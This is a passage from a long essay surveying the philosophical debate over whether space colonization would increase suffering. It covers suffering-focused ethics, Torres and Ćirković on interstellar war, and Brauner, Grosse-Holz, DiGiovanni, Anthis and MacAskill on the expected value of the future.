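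In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding offers a milder example. Two children can ride a roller coaster together or not at all. One would love it, the other would find it very unpleasant, and both would be perfectly fine on the ground. Most of us would keep them off, and Vinding believes many people would do the same however many other children would love the ride. This removes some of the complications, because nobody starts out badly off and the other children's enjoyment doesn't depend on the frightened child's misery. But the ride would still involve forcing that child on and making them the worst off, so Ord could explain our reaction as before.

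### Drawing the line

Most people think enough happiness could make up for a pinprick. Anyone who thinks happiness can outweigh small pains but not extreme suffering has to say where extreme suffering begins.

Ord argues that every possible line is arbitrary. Like Tomasik with his falling temperatures, he goes down a series of barely distinguishable pains, from agony to a pinprick, and concludes that a million people in agony are only finitely worse than one person with a pinprick. He assumes that a happy year would make up for the pinprick, so enough happy years should make up for the million people in agony. Someone who disagrees must believe that a barely noticeable increase in pain, one extra pinprick, or some tiny amount of value decides whether happiness can outweigh suffering.

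The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that Ord has assumed his conclusion. If the badness of every pain is an ordinary number and the numbers add up, then enough mild pains must be as bad as any agony, but that is what his opponents deny. They can say that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely worse" or naming a sharp threshold.

That complaint about the numbers is fair, but the problem remains without them. Suppose that for every pain in the series, some number of the next milder pain would be at least as bad. Then, step by step down the series, some number of pinpricks would be at least as bad as the agony. To avoid this conclusion, one must say that somewhere in the series, no number of slightly milder pains would be at least as bad as one slightly stronger pain. That boundary could be blurred, with a stretch of pains that we can't definitely compare.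 Some people accept the conclusion about pinpricks instead. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the utilitarian verdict that enough tiny irritations are worse than torturing one person.

Vinding would classify suffering by the sufferer's own judgment. It counts as "black" if the person judges, even for a moment, that nothing could outweigh it, and as "red" if it is intense but the person makes no such judgment. For animals and others who can't make such judgments, he would go by whether their suffering is comparably intense.

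He gives the example of Dax Cowart, who suffered terrible burns in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him for ten months against his will, though he repeatedly said he wanted to die. Cowart later earned a law degree, married and described himself as happy, but still wished he had not been treated. Since he had known both the agony and a life he called happy, we can't dismiss his judgment as the view of someone in too much pain to remember what happiness is like.

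Other survivors of terrible suffering are glad to have lived, so Cowart's case shows only that the judgment can last, not that it is correct for everyone. Vinding's rule also implies that a split second of black suffering is worse than any length of red suffering, which he accepts in theory. A person in bliss might judge that this happiness outweighs even the worst agony. Vinding doubts that such states exist, but says that if the verdicts conflicted, we should side with whoever is worst off. That choice is humane, but it is a further moral commitment that someone who began by respecting people's judgments of their own experiences need not share.

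Probabilities also require a line. Mogensen mentions but sets aside philosopher Michael Huemer's objection that views like this have absurd results when extended to risky choices. If we may never risk torture for the sake of happiness, then driving a friend to a wedding is wrong, because a crash could leave someone burning in the wreck. If each one-in-a-billion risk is acceptable, then a civilization that takes 10²³ of them can expect 10¹⁴ victims, which is the kind of outcome the view was meant to forbid.

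### An empty universe

If one tortured life outweighs any number of wonderful ones, then an empty universe is better than almost any large civilization, however good. Mogensen considers this the view's worst implication. He suggests setting the threshold for an unacceptable life so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. If nobody does, the view no longer favors an empty universe, but it also gives us no clear reason to oppose colonization. If some human lives have already crossed the threshold, the Omelas argument is strong, but extinction also becomes attractive.

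His other reply is more useful, and resembles the Center for Reducing Suffering's answer to Smart. The view only ranks outcomes, so someone can accept it and still have powerful reasons to preserve humanity. But the view does imply that a painless end to humanity would be an improvement, which will trouble most people.

Ord shows how strange the stricter versions are by imagining a utopia where someone pricks a thumb while smelling a rose. If no happiness can outweigh any suffering, we should reduce everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that he has biased us by starting with a utopia and asking us to destroy it. It says we should instead start with nothing and choose between creating a world of intense bliss with some pain in it and one where everyone is perfectly content.

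Starting with nothing is the right way to ask the question about distant galaxies, since nobody lives there whose happiness we would take away. This framing also seems to affect people's answers. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* reports that participants in the main study by Caviola and colleagues wanted at least three happy people for each unhappy one. In a pilot that asked 172 people about creating a new world, the median answer was a hundred to one. Althaus and Gloor's example easily exceeds both ratios. But in another small survey, about 45 percent of 99 people said that no amount of happiness would persuade them to endure even a minute of extreme suffering.

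Classical utilitarianism also has a frightening implication, which the same critique calls "creating hell to please the blissful". Suppose we could make 10³⁵ blissful beings happier by a millionth of a unit each, but only by creating 10²⁵ tortured lives with a thousand units of suffering each. Classical utilitarianism implies that we should, because the gain is 10²⁹ units and the loss is 10²⁸. Someone who rejects the refusal to trade suffering for happiness because it implies that an empty universe is better must therefore explain why creating this hell is easier to accept. Ord's argument about the missing line is a better reason to reject that refusal, because it doesn't rely on our reactions to worlds that none of us can picture.

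Vinding accepts that it would have been better if the world had never existed, and says the fault is in the world, not his principle. But he doesn't conclude that people who share his view should try to stop colonization. If colonization is unavoidable, he would rather that people who care about suffering took part, and he warns that "dogmatic opposition" could be astronomically bad if it persuaded only compassionate people to stay home.

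## Torres against Bostrom's priority rule, and Ćirković's reply

For its first decade, the reversed argument appeared mainly on forums and websites. It entered academic futures studies in June 2018, when the journal *Futures* published *Space colonization and suffering risks* by Phil Torres, a philosopher who now writes as Émile P. Torres. In the paper, Torres attacks "maxipok", a rule of thumb that Bostrom drew from his astronomical figures. As stated by MacAskill and Assadi (2026) in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the rule is that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

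Maxipok doesn't mention space, so it favors colonization only if spreading out makes a catastrophe less likely, and Torres thinks it may make one more likely. Someone who followed maxipok and believed Torres would oppose colonization too, because a war that wiped out our descendants is the kind of outcome the rule is meant to prevent. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether colonization would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Ćirković (2019) replied in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, and he says he isn't defending maxipok either.

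### From separate colonies to war

Torres summarized the argument for Nautilus magazine in July 2018. It starts with the claim that space colonists would diverge. Natural selection would change them differently on each planet, and technology that alters bodies and brains would change them faster. Eventually, their descendants might differ in emotions and lifespans as well as languages and religions, and some might doubt that others were conscious.

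Such neighbors would find it hard to trust each other. If one builds defenses, the other may take them for preparations to attack and arm itself in turn. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone involved wants peace.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape this trap by submitting to a ruler strong enough to keep order, which he called a Leviathan. Torres thinks space is too big for a Leviathan to police effectively, because messages and ships would take too long to arrive. A message to the star Gliese 581 takes about 20 years. A ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years, and nobody on Earth would hear of its arrival for another 20.

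Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites a rough limit that Kevin Kohler derived from the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which is that a government can't function if a message takes more than about three months to arrive, or an army more than about six. Mars is well within both limits, since messages take minutes and the Mariner 7 probe made the trip in 128 days. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, so even a message would take about 17 times the three-month limit.

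These figures support Ćirković's complaint that Torres lumps together settling the Solar System, nearby stars and other galaxies, and he is right that nothing in the argument makes a Martian war likely. But Kohler's figures contradict his claim that delays of years or decades are comparable to those of ancient empires. He adds that people who lived much longer might cope with longer delays, but their patience would help more with collecting taxes than with stopping an attack.

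Without a Leviathan, civilizations could still try to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Attackers might use redirected asteroids or powerful lasers. Torres doubts deterrence would work among what could be billions of species, because victims might not know who had attacked them. A peaceful civilization might then strike first, simply because it feared what a neighbor could do later. Torres concludes that we should put off colonization, and that "the longer the delay, the better".

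Torres's argument rests mainly on war and mentions painful simulations and new biospheres only in passing. It doesn't need suffering programs or a high exchange rate, so a classical utilitarian could accept the conclusion. But the wars would have to be very bad or very common. Suppose a peaceful life is worth +1 and a life ruined by war −9. The average is then zero if one life in ten is ruined, and positive if fewer are. How the wars end also matters. A weapon that killed everyone instantly would be a disaster for Bostrom, but it would prevent future suffering as well as future happiness.

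### How likely does the war have to be?

John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), isn't sure whether Torres thinks war is likely or only that we can't rule it out. Torres's paper suggests that war is likely. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Torres counts a Hobbesian state of war among "the most probable results" of colonization.

That is hard to establish because the argument has so many steps. Suppose the colonists' divergence, their mistrust, the lack of a Leviathan, the failure of deterrence and the decision to strike each have a 70 percent chance, given the steps before it. The whole sequence then has only a 17 percent chance. But in a galaxy with many civilizations, the sequence would have many chances to happen.

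Torres recommends replacing maxipok with "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A war across a galaxy could be far worse than anything that could happen on one planet, so maximin opposes colonization however unlikely the war is. Maximin gives suffering no special weight, but it lets the worst case override everything else, including any amount of likely happiness. It therefore brings back much of the priority on avoiding bad outcomes that the argument had seemed not to need.

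Danaher has a good objection to this. People who act on remote but terrible possibilities are the sort who would attack a neighbor as a precaution. If the colonies themselves followed maximin, they would be more likely to start the wars Torres fears.

### Would our descendants still fight?

Ćirković's first main objection is that Torres applies Hobbes's account of human beings to creatures who would no longer be human in the relevant sense. Aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward relatives came from natural selection. Minds that copied themselves as software and redesigned themselves at will would have no genes to pass on and little reason to keep those drives. Ćirković expects them to be more peaceful than we are, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks otherwise.

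I doubt this would reassure Hobbes. — 

The security dilemma requires only that both sides want to survive and can't verify each other's intentions, not that either has aggressive instincts. Those conditions could apply to software as much as to people.

Ćirković also undermines his own objection. To show that absurd goals won't spread through space, he imagines a "spaceship maximizer" competing with a paperclip maximizer. The spaceship maximizer wins, leaves more descendants and fills the universe with its values. But this is natural selection, which favors whoever expands best. He can't rely on competition to eliminate paperclip maximizers while also assuming that our descendants will no longer compete.

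### Can a first strike work?

Ćirković's points about the logistics of war are better. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances to reach defenders who knew the territory and had their forces nearby. The defenders could also destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal. A civilization that wanted more resources could instead go to one of the billions of undefended stars. Fanatics might still want to spread their beliefs, but radio would take fewer resources than war, and Ćirković notes that religions today rely on "televangelists rather than crusades".

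This is a good answer to the worry about wars of greed and a fair one to the worry about wars of fanaticism, but the wars Torres predicts begin with fear. Someone who attacks out of fear doesn't need to capture anything, only to destroy the threat. Danaher thinks that isolated colonies with no shared resources would have little reason to care about each other, which is plausible as long as they can't harm each other.

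Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy contained in the mass of more than 3,000 suns. That rules out the galaxy-destroying weapons in Torres's paper. But the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released about 4 × 10²³ joules, roughly 10²⁷ times less, and an attacker wouldn't need much more than that to devastate a planet.

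Whether defenders could stop such an attack depends on how much warning they had. If they see the launch, their warning is the missile's travel time minus the time that light takes to reach them:

| Attacker's location | Missile at 25% of light speed | Missile at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon Eridani, 10.5 light-years away | 31.5 years | 39 days |
| Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away | 7.5 million years | 25,000 years |

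Beren Millidge, in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), argues that defenders would usually have the advantage, though he cautions that he is not a physicist. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes, he points out that invasion ships must carry the fuel they need to brake on arrival, so the launch has to accelerate that fuel too. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship, the attackers must launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrives.

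A laser beam doesn't have to slow down at its target, and it arrives without warning. An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, objects that Millidge neglects diffraction, the spreading of a beam as it travels. Infrared light from a mirror a kilometer wide would spread to well over a hundred times the distance between the Earth and the Sun by the time it reached Andromeda. This supports Millidge's conclusion, because it makes a laser attack on another galaxy harder. But at Epsilon Eridani, the beam from a ten-kilometer mirror would be only about as wide as the Earth. The case for defense is therefore strong between galaxies and much weaker between neighboring stars, where the first distant colonies would probably be.

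Defenders scattered across many habitats would be harder to wipe out, which would make a first strike riskier. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that enough of them survive to retaliate, and a 50 percent chance that the survivors work out who attacked. A first strike then brings a 45 percent chance of retaliation. If retaliation would be as bad as being attacked, striking first makes sense only for a civilization that thinks its neighbor is more than 45 percent likely to attack. Torres is right that anonymity weakens deterrence, but deterrence would have to be much weaker before peaceful civilizations had good reason to strike first.

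### Diversity and the price of order

Ćirković finds the attack on diversity the darkest part of Torres's paper. He argues that if diversity leads to war, we should also fear it on Earth, where people will redesign themselves too and enemies live much closer together. We would then have to suppress diversity everywhere. He calls this conclusion repugnant and says that history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

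This reading leaves out that Torres blames war on diversity without a government, and Earth can have governments. But Ćirković is right to ask what people would give up for such a government, since Torres refers to "the minor cost of some civilizational freedoms". Ćirković also admits in a footnote that much of his complaint could apply to Bostrom's idea of a single authority controlling the world.

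MacAskill and Assadi show how maxipok can go wrong here. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but would also make the whole future 5 percent worse by locking in authoritarian control. They split the effect of any choice into two parts:

change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and V is the value of the future if we do. The subscript 0 marks the present course and 1 the alternative. If V₀ is 1, the government adds 0.01 by making survival more likely and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, for a net change of −0.04. Under maxipok, only the gain in survival counts, so the rule still favors the government. This objection to the rule is more direct than Torres's because it holds even if colonization is perfectly safe.

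Gottlieb shares some of Ćirković's doubts about blaming space expansion for diversity. He is responding to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose ideas inspired Torres's paper. Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) lists six ways that expansion could lead to catastrophe. Gottlieb points out that people will modify their bodies and brains whether or not they leave Earth, and that distant laboratories might make dangerous research safer. He says less against the worry that expansion could lead to war. After discussing *The Expanse*, a series of novels in which people from the asteroid belt bombard Earth, he suspects that "there really may be an issue here".

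In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) defends people who say "we" when they mean all of humanity. He argues that humans are a single species, so it makes no sense to ask which humanity a colony would save. That is true now, but Torres worries about what happens when there is no longer a single "we", and Ćirković's earlier reply to Torres called it "rather indisputable" that colonization would produce diversity.

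### What if someone else gets there first?

Torres's paper leaves out alien life, as Ćirković complains, and the *Nautilus* article says that the argument assumes no other civilization can colonize space. Ćirković thinks this makes the argument self-defeating, because if we stay home, a later intelligent species will take the galaxy instead. And if Torres is right about how such civilizations behave, they will find Earth an easy target.

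The omission matters, but considering aliens doesn't prove Ćirković right. They might cause more or less suffering than we would, and as Tomasik's calculation showed, the case for colonizing space first depends on how likely they are to arrive and how much better we would be. Being an easy target is a reason to spread out if the aim is survival, but adding more armed civilizations to a galaxy already at war may not reduce suffering.

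Ćirković says that Torres also ignores the good that simulations could do, which he thinks would make up for the bad "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". This is wrong about absolute negative utilitarianism, which gives happiness no value. Ćirković also corrects Torres's figure for the lives at stake from 10³⁸ to his own 10⁴⁶, though if the wars did happen, the larger number would only make them worse.

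### Is space the only long-term option?

Nobody in this debate denies that humanity will go extinct if it stays on Earth forever. Torres accepts that the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. Ćirković puts the yearly chance of an asteroid impact that wipes out humanity at about one in 100 million, which implies about ten such impacts over a billion years.

However, the same figure means that a thousand-year delay would carry only about a one in 100,000 chance of such an impact. It also weakens one of Gottlieb's replies to Deudney. Deudney fears that colonists could steer asteroids toward Earth, and Gottlieb answers that bases throughout the Solar System would help to deflect natural ones. But the natural risk is only about one in a million per century, so a slightly larger chance of a deliberate strike would cancel the whole benefit.

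Human-made dangers are more urgent. Gottlieb cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and argues that colonies would help because a disaster in one place need not reach the others. They can't protect against dangers that would reach everyone, and he follows Ord in counting a hostile artificial intelligence among these. Suppose that in each century there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, and otherwise a separate 10 percent chance that each settlement is destroyed:

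| Independent settlements | Chance that all are lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% |
| 3 | 5.1% |

The second settlement lowers the risk by about 8.5 percentage points, and the third by less than one. A small added risk of war could therefore outweigh the benefit of the third settlement, but only a large one would outweigh the benefit of the second. The risks to real settlements in the Solar System would be less independent than this calculation assumes, but the pattern suggests that humanity could get most of the protection from a few colonies close enough to govern.

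All this concerns survival, but the reversed argument depends on whether the survivors' lives would be good. Gottlieb addresses this by comparing a person's exchange rate between happiness and suffering with the ratio of the two that the person expects. Gottlieb expects a fairly high ratio of happiness to suffering, because much suffering is a by-product that better technology could remove. For example, farm animals suffer because people want meat, and colonists who can't keep cattle would have a reason to improve meat grown from cells. The argument applies less well to war, because soldiers do harm on purpose.

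He also denies that a larger population with more total suffering is a catastrophe in itself. He takes his test case from Kovic's *Risks of space colonization* (2021), also published in *Futures*. In it, ten billion people live on Earth much as they do today, two billion on Venus have chronic lung disease, and half a million on Mars are sicker still. Gottlieb thinks this is better than having no colonies, provided that the colonists' lives are worth living. He thinks we should colonize space, but says he isn't especially confident.

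### Stopping at the Solar System

Peppiatt, who wrote *The Case Against The Stars* during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, includes war and permanent totalitarian rule among the dangers to human colonists. The summary's claim that the book is the first systematic critique of the longtermist case for colonization is true only on a narrow reading, since Torres had attacked Bostrom's version of that case eight years earlier and Deudney had written a book against expansion.

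Peppiatt asks for less than Torres does. In a reply to a reader, Peppiatt says the argument is aimed at irreversible steps, such as launching self-replicating probes or founding independent colonies that could expand further. It leaves room for settlements within the Solar System, which might be easier to govern. This position fits Kohler's limits and avoids Ćirković's complaint about treating Mars like a distant galaxy. It is also closer than Torres's to the view of Tomasik, who wants to reduce the risks without opposing other people's hopes for space.

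Peppiatt's standard of evidence is still low. A risk counts if its probability is reliably above zero, even if nobody can say how bad the result would be. Danaher had asked for a clearer account of how plausible a catastrophe must be before we act on it, and "above zero" would rule out a great deal.

The boundary may also be hard to enforce. A Martian colony protects humanity from a disaster on Earth only if it can survive without Earth's help. Such a colony may eventually be able to build its own starships, and Earth might have no peaceful way to stop it.

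## Is the expected future good? Brauner and Grosse-Holz against DiGiovanni

Torres and Ćirković mostly argued about war, which leaves open whether a future without a catastrophe would be good. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to settle that question by combining every consideration they could find. They assume that welfare adds up across beings and that creating a happy being is good. They conclude that preventing human extinction does good on most such views and is roughly neutral even for someone who focuses strongly on suffering.

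Anthony DiGiovanni replied to Brauner and Grosse-Holz on the EA Forum in 2021. He thinks they are probably right for people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally, but he denies that their conclusion is robust.

### Extrapolating from Earth

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine the present world, including its farms and wildlife, spreading to other planets. They think most human lives are worth living and most lives on factory farms are not. Wild animals' lives are harder to judge, and insects and spiders alone outnumber humans by at least 100 million to one.

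In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Suppose, for example, that a human has 10¹¹ neurons, an insect has 10⁵, and the future contains 10,000 insects per person. By neuron count, an insect counts for a millionth of a human, so the 10,000 insects together count for a hundredth of a person. By square roots, each insect counts for a thousandth of a human, so together they count for ten people. At today's ratio, insects would outweigh us on either method, so the optimistic result also seems to require that they become much scarcer relative to people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this, but they admit that changing a few of their guesses could reverse the result.

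DiGiovanni agrees that extrapolation is a poor guide. Someone in 1921 who trusted moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have failed to foresee factory farming. DiGiovanni also doubts that human survival would help wild animals. Even a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wildlife, or simulations of it, to a million Earth-sized planets adds one Earth's worth of wild animals on average, which would cancel the benefit of relieving the suffering of every wild animal on Earth.

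### What future agents will want

The 2018 essay's central argument concerns the motives of future agents, who might want what we would want after long reflection, something unrelated, or the exact opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think opposite preferences will be rare, because there are vastly more ways to differ from us than to want the exact opposite. A paperclip maximizer, for example, has no particular aversion to flourishing lives. They attribute most of the suffering humans cause to indifference or laziness. They add that laws restrain the cruel minority, so if 5 percent of a society wanted to torment some group and 95 percent objected, fewer than 5 percent would do it.

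Indifference can still be disastrous, as factory farming shows. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that powerless minds, such as worker programs, could far outnumber the agents in charge. They answer that minds built for happiness will produce much more feeling per unit of energy than worker programs produce by accident. They point out that the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and only a fraction of this goes to conscious experience.

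How much this helps depends on the numbers. Suppose worker programs use 99.9 percent of a civilization's resources and produce one unit of suffering per unit of resources. If the remaining 0.1 percent goes to minds that produce 10,000 units of happiness per unit of resources, happiness outweighs suffering by about ten to one. If those minds produce only 100, suffering outweighs happiness by about ten to one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that colonization looks good on a majority, "but not overwhelming majority", of welfare-based views.

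They also consider whether competition would eliminate kindness. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that evolution will select for patience instead of selfishness, because patient altruists will gather resources first and do good later. DiGiovanni replies that patient agents need not be kind, since a paperclip maximizer or a dictator who found a way to live forever could also wait.

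His other objection applies to people who think a good life needs many ingredients, such as friendship, freedom and contact with reality. They would see little value in a galaxy of blissful minds in vats, but would still think a galaxy of minds in pain was terrible. Suppose a civilization devotes a hundred times as many resources to creating good things as to causing suffering, but only one attempt in a thousand gets all the ingredients right. The suffering would then outweigh the good by ten to one. A classical utilitarian can ignore this objection, because on that view simple pleasure is enough to make a life good. But it is a serious problem for anyone who rejects hedonium and still relies on deliberately created bliss to make the future good.

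### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

DiGiovanni also rejects the assumption that enough happiness can compensate for any amount of suffering. He appeals to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. To illustrate, one possible world has ten billion people with 100 units of happiness each, or 10¹² in total. Another has a trillion people in torment, at −1,000 units each, and 10¹⁷ people whose lives are barely worth living, at +0.1 each. Its total is 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁵, or 9 × 10¹⁵, so it is better than the first according to classical utilitarianism.

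Raising the exchange rate to a million doesn't avoid this conclusion. It only raises the number of barely good lives the second world needs from more than 10¹⁶ to more than 10²². To avoid the conclusion entirely, DiGiovanni favors views on which no amount of happiness makes up for sufficiently intense suffering. Like Mogensen's proof, this challenges the ethics of the optimistic case, not its predictions. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that the challenge is decisive, because Arrhenius also proved that several principles, each very hard to deny, can't all be true.

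A reader may dislike the example mainly because the lives meant to compensate for the torment are so poor. That reader can still accept the future Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe, in which much of the value comes from blissful lives.

### If humans die out

So far we have compared human colonization with an empty universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another species from Earth, or aliens, might colonize space if we don't, and they put the probability at about 30 percent. Preventing extinction is then worth the value of human colonization minus 30 percent of the value of non-human colonization, as in Finnveden's formula.

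They expect this to change pessimists' minds more than optimists'. Suppose the others would create as much happiness and suffering in total as we would, but with half our ratio of happiness to suffering:

| | Happiness and suffering if humans colonize | Net value for humans | Net value for others | Value of preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1 and 2 | −1 | −1.8 | −0.46 |
| Optimist | 2 and 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

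The pessimist's estimate rises by about half, while the optimist's stays the same. Someone who thought both equally likely to be right would raise their own estimate from zero to +0.27.

But −0.46 is still negative. DiGiovanni observes that a pessimist should want to prevent extinction only if other civilizations would be bad enough to outweigh the chance that they never colonize space. If the chance that they do is 30 percent, they would have to be about 3.3 times as bad as we would. The threshold should be even higher, because later colonizers would reach less of the universe. As with Tomasik's similar threshold, nobody knows enough about other civilizations to say whether they would meet it.

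Brauner and Grosse-Holz also hope that our descendants would relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They offer some "wild guesses". There is a 20 percent chance that the universe already contains beings or things we would care about. In that case, altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing what is bad. And altruists would control 40 times as many resources as people who want the opposite. DiGiovanni accepts everything except the last guess, which he would lower to 10 to 1 at most. The table counts only resources that someone spends on helping or harming others:

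| Altruistic to anti-altruistic resources | Share that creates suffering | Share that relieves it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 2.5% | 4.9% | Less suffering |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 4.8% | About even |
| 10 to 1 | 10% | 4.5% | More suffering |

A bigger problem is that the estimate counts new suffering only when someone wants to cause it. It leaves out programs that suffer because they are useful and animals that suffer because someone likes wilderness, which were the cases that originally worried Tomasik.

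The remaining argument, which Tomasik made about nuclear war, is that work against extinction also prevents disasters that would leave a more brutal civilization. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that the long-term benefit of this is about half that of avoiding extinction. DiGiovanni replies that people who want to prevent extinction tend to work on the dangers most likely to leave no survivors, where this added benefit is smallest. He argues that anyone who mainly wants peace and cooperation should fund those directly. Like Tomasik, he firmly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, and he adds that the attempt could cause disasters short of extinction.

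### Leaving the choice to our descendants

A popular reply to this uncertainty is that if humanity survives, it can still decide not to colonize space, whereas extinction would remove the choice. The benefit of keeping that choice open until people know more is called the option value of survival.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the benefit small. They illustrate the problem with invented values for colonization, depending on who controls the future and whether suffering deserves special weight:

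| Correct moral view | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering has priority | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness also counts | −5 | +100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, colonization is worth −3.75 on average. If the good people can cancel it when they discover that suffering has priority, the −10 becomes zero, which raises the average only to −1.25. The indifferent people never cancel anything, so the option prevents the mildly bad outcome but not the terrible one.

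In a separate model, the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90 percent probability, and the option adds 0.07. If those values follow a bell curve centered on zero, survivors who always recognized and refused a bad future would add about 0.22. The estimate of 0.07 is therefore roughly a third of what perfect judgment would add.

Tomasik had already written, in a remark Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, that "Human(e) values have only a mild degree of control in the present", and he doubted that they would ever have much more. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022) develops this doubt into the objection that it is circular to defend survival by saying it gives humanity more options. People who question the value of survival mostly do so because they expect humanity to use its options badly.

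Anthis also points out that humanity has no easy way to end itself. Nobody could prevent extinction in the 2020s and then reverse the decision in the 2030s, and once self-replicating probes have left, nobody could recall them all. He allows that the option is worth more to people who expect to have real influence over what the survivors do, or who think most of the danger comes from something other than human choices.

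### Anthis's list

Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered too few arguments. His list has six that favor human expansion, six against it and eleven that could go either way. The arguments in favor include historical progress, the benefits of cooperation and the possibility that future people will discover moral truths. The arguments against include humanity's record of cruelty, the use of suffering as a threat, and the failure of wealth to make people reliably happy.

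Some evidence can support either side. One could call factory farming unintentional, because people want meat and not suffering, and conclude that good intentions will eventually prevail, or call it intentional, because people could stop and don't. Anthis warns readers not to count the same fact twice.

Anthis scored each argument, then combined his own or other people's estimates using several methods. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much the total depends on whose estimates are combined and how, not the odds of a good or bad future. Anthis advises treating them with great caution.

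He recommends "cautious longtermism", which means making sure that the future would be worth living in before humanity colonizes the universe. He would move some effort from preventing extinction to improving the lives that may follow, for example by widening the range of beings people care about. He argues that preventing extinction would need a highly positive expected value to compete with other good options. This argument is easier for critics to defend than the claim that the future will be bad, and his scores support it better than they support outright pessimism.

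### Survival or flourishing?

By 2025, people who expected a good future were asking a similar question. In March, the EA Forum held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* on whether additional effort should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. As part of it, Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, whose participants included Mogensen.

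MacAskill favored improving the future, mainly because so few people work on it. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 0.1 percent chance that all of its roughly 340 million people die would be worth about $3.4 trillion. MacAskill didn't expect the government to spend that much, but he thought the figure showed a large hidden demand for safety, whereas hardly anyone cares how distant galaxies are used. Tremlett doubted that the $10 million value, which is meant for ordinary safety rules, could apply to the end of a country.

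Mogensen objected that extinction is permanent, while improvements in values or institutions may fade. MacAskill answered that some of them could become permanent too, for instance if advanced AI enforced them. He thought such a lock-in quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

They also had to decide what counts as extinction, and much of the disagreement over its probability is about whether machines count as survivors. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return this century at 1 to 5 percent, counting only the end of all intelligent life from Earth. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk at around 90 percent without a moratorium, because he doesn't think AI survivors would matter morally. A voter in *Discussion thread Existential Choices Debate Week* said that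 nearly all work on existential risk from AI is about improving futures where "we" survive, even if every human dies.

MacAskill also raised a difficulty for anyone who relies on Bostrom's figures. He described a happy, peaceful society that stays in the Solar System for five billion years. Since about 10²² stars are within reach, a classical utilitarian may have to consider this society nearly worthless compared with what is possible, which MacAskill finds wild. He is also reluctant to accept a 90 percent chance of extinction for a 10 percent chance of a society 20 times as large, although the gamble has twice the expected value. If additional happiness has diminishing value, much of the scale in Bostrom's argument stops mattering. But if additional suffering doesn't become less bad in the same way, the reversed argument keeps its full scale and becomes stronger.

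In August 2025 MacAskill published a series of essays on these questions. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* summarizes his model, in which the value of the future is the chance that we survive multiplied by how well things go if we do. Suppose the chance of survival is 90 percent and survivors would achieve 25 percent of the best possible future. The future is then worth 0.225. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.025. Achieving the best possible future, with the chance of survival unchanged, would add 0.675, or 27 times as much.

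This shows that there is more room to improve the future than to secure it, but not that improving it is easier. *Introducing Better Futures*, the first essay in the series, claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark of priority". In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader calls MacAskill's central argument surprisingly robust but finds the series often too speculative. MacAskill and Assadi's 2026 attack on maxipok continues this line of thought. It brings the optimists close to what Tomasik recommended in 2011, when he left survival aside and worked on values, although MacAskill worries mostly about merely mediocre futures.

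### When nobody knows the sign

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, considers what follows if we have no idea whether the distant future will be good or bad. Expert forecasts of politics and economics become little better than chance within about five years, but estimates of the future's value need to hold for hundreds of millions of years. If every possible utopia has an equally likely dystopia to match it, the expected value of the distant future is zero.

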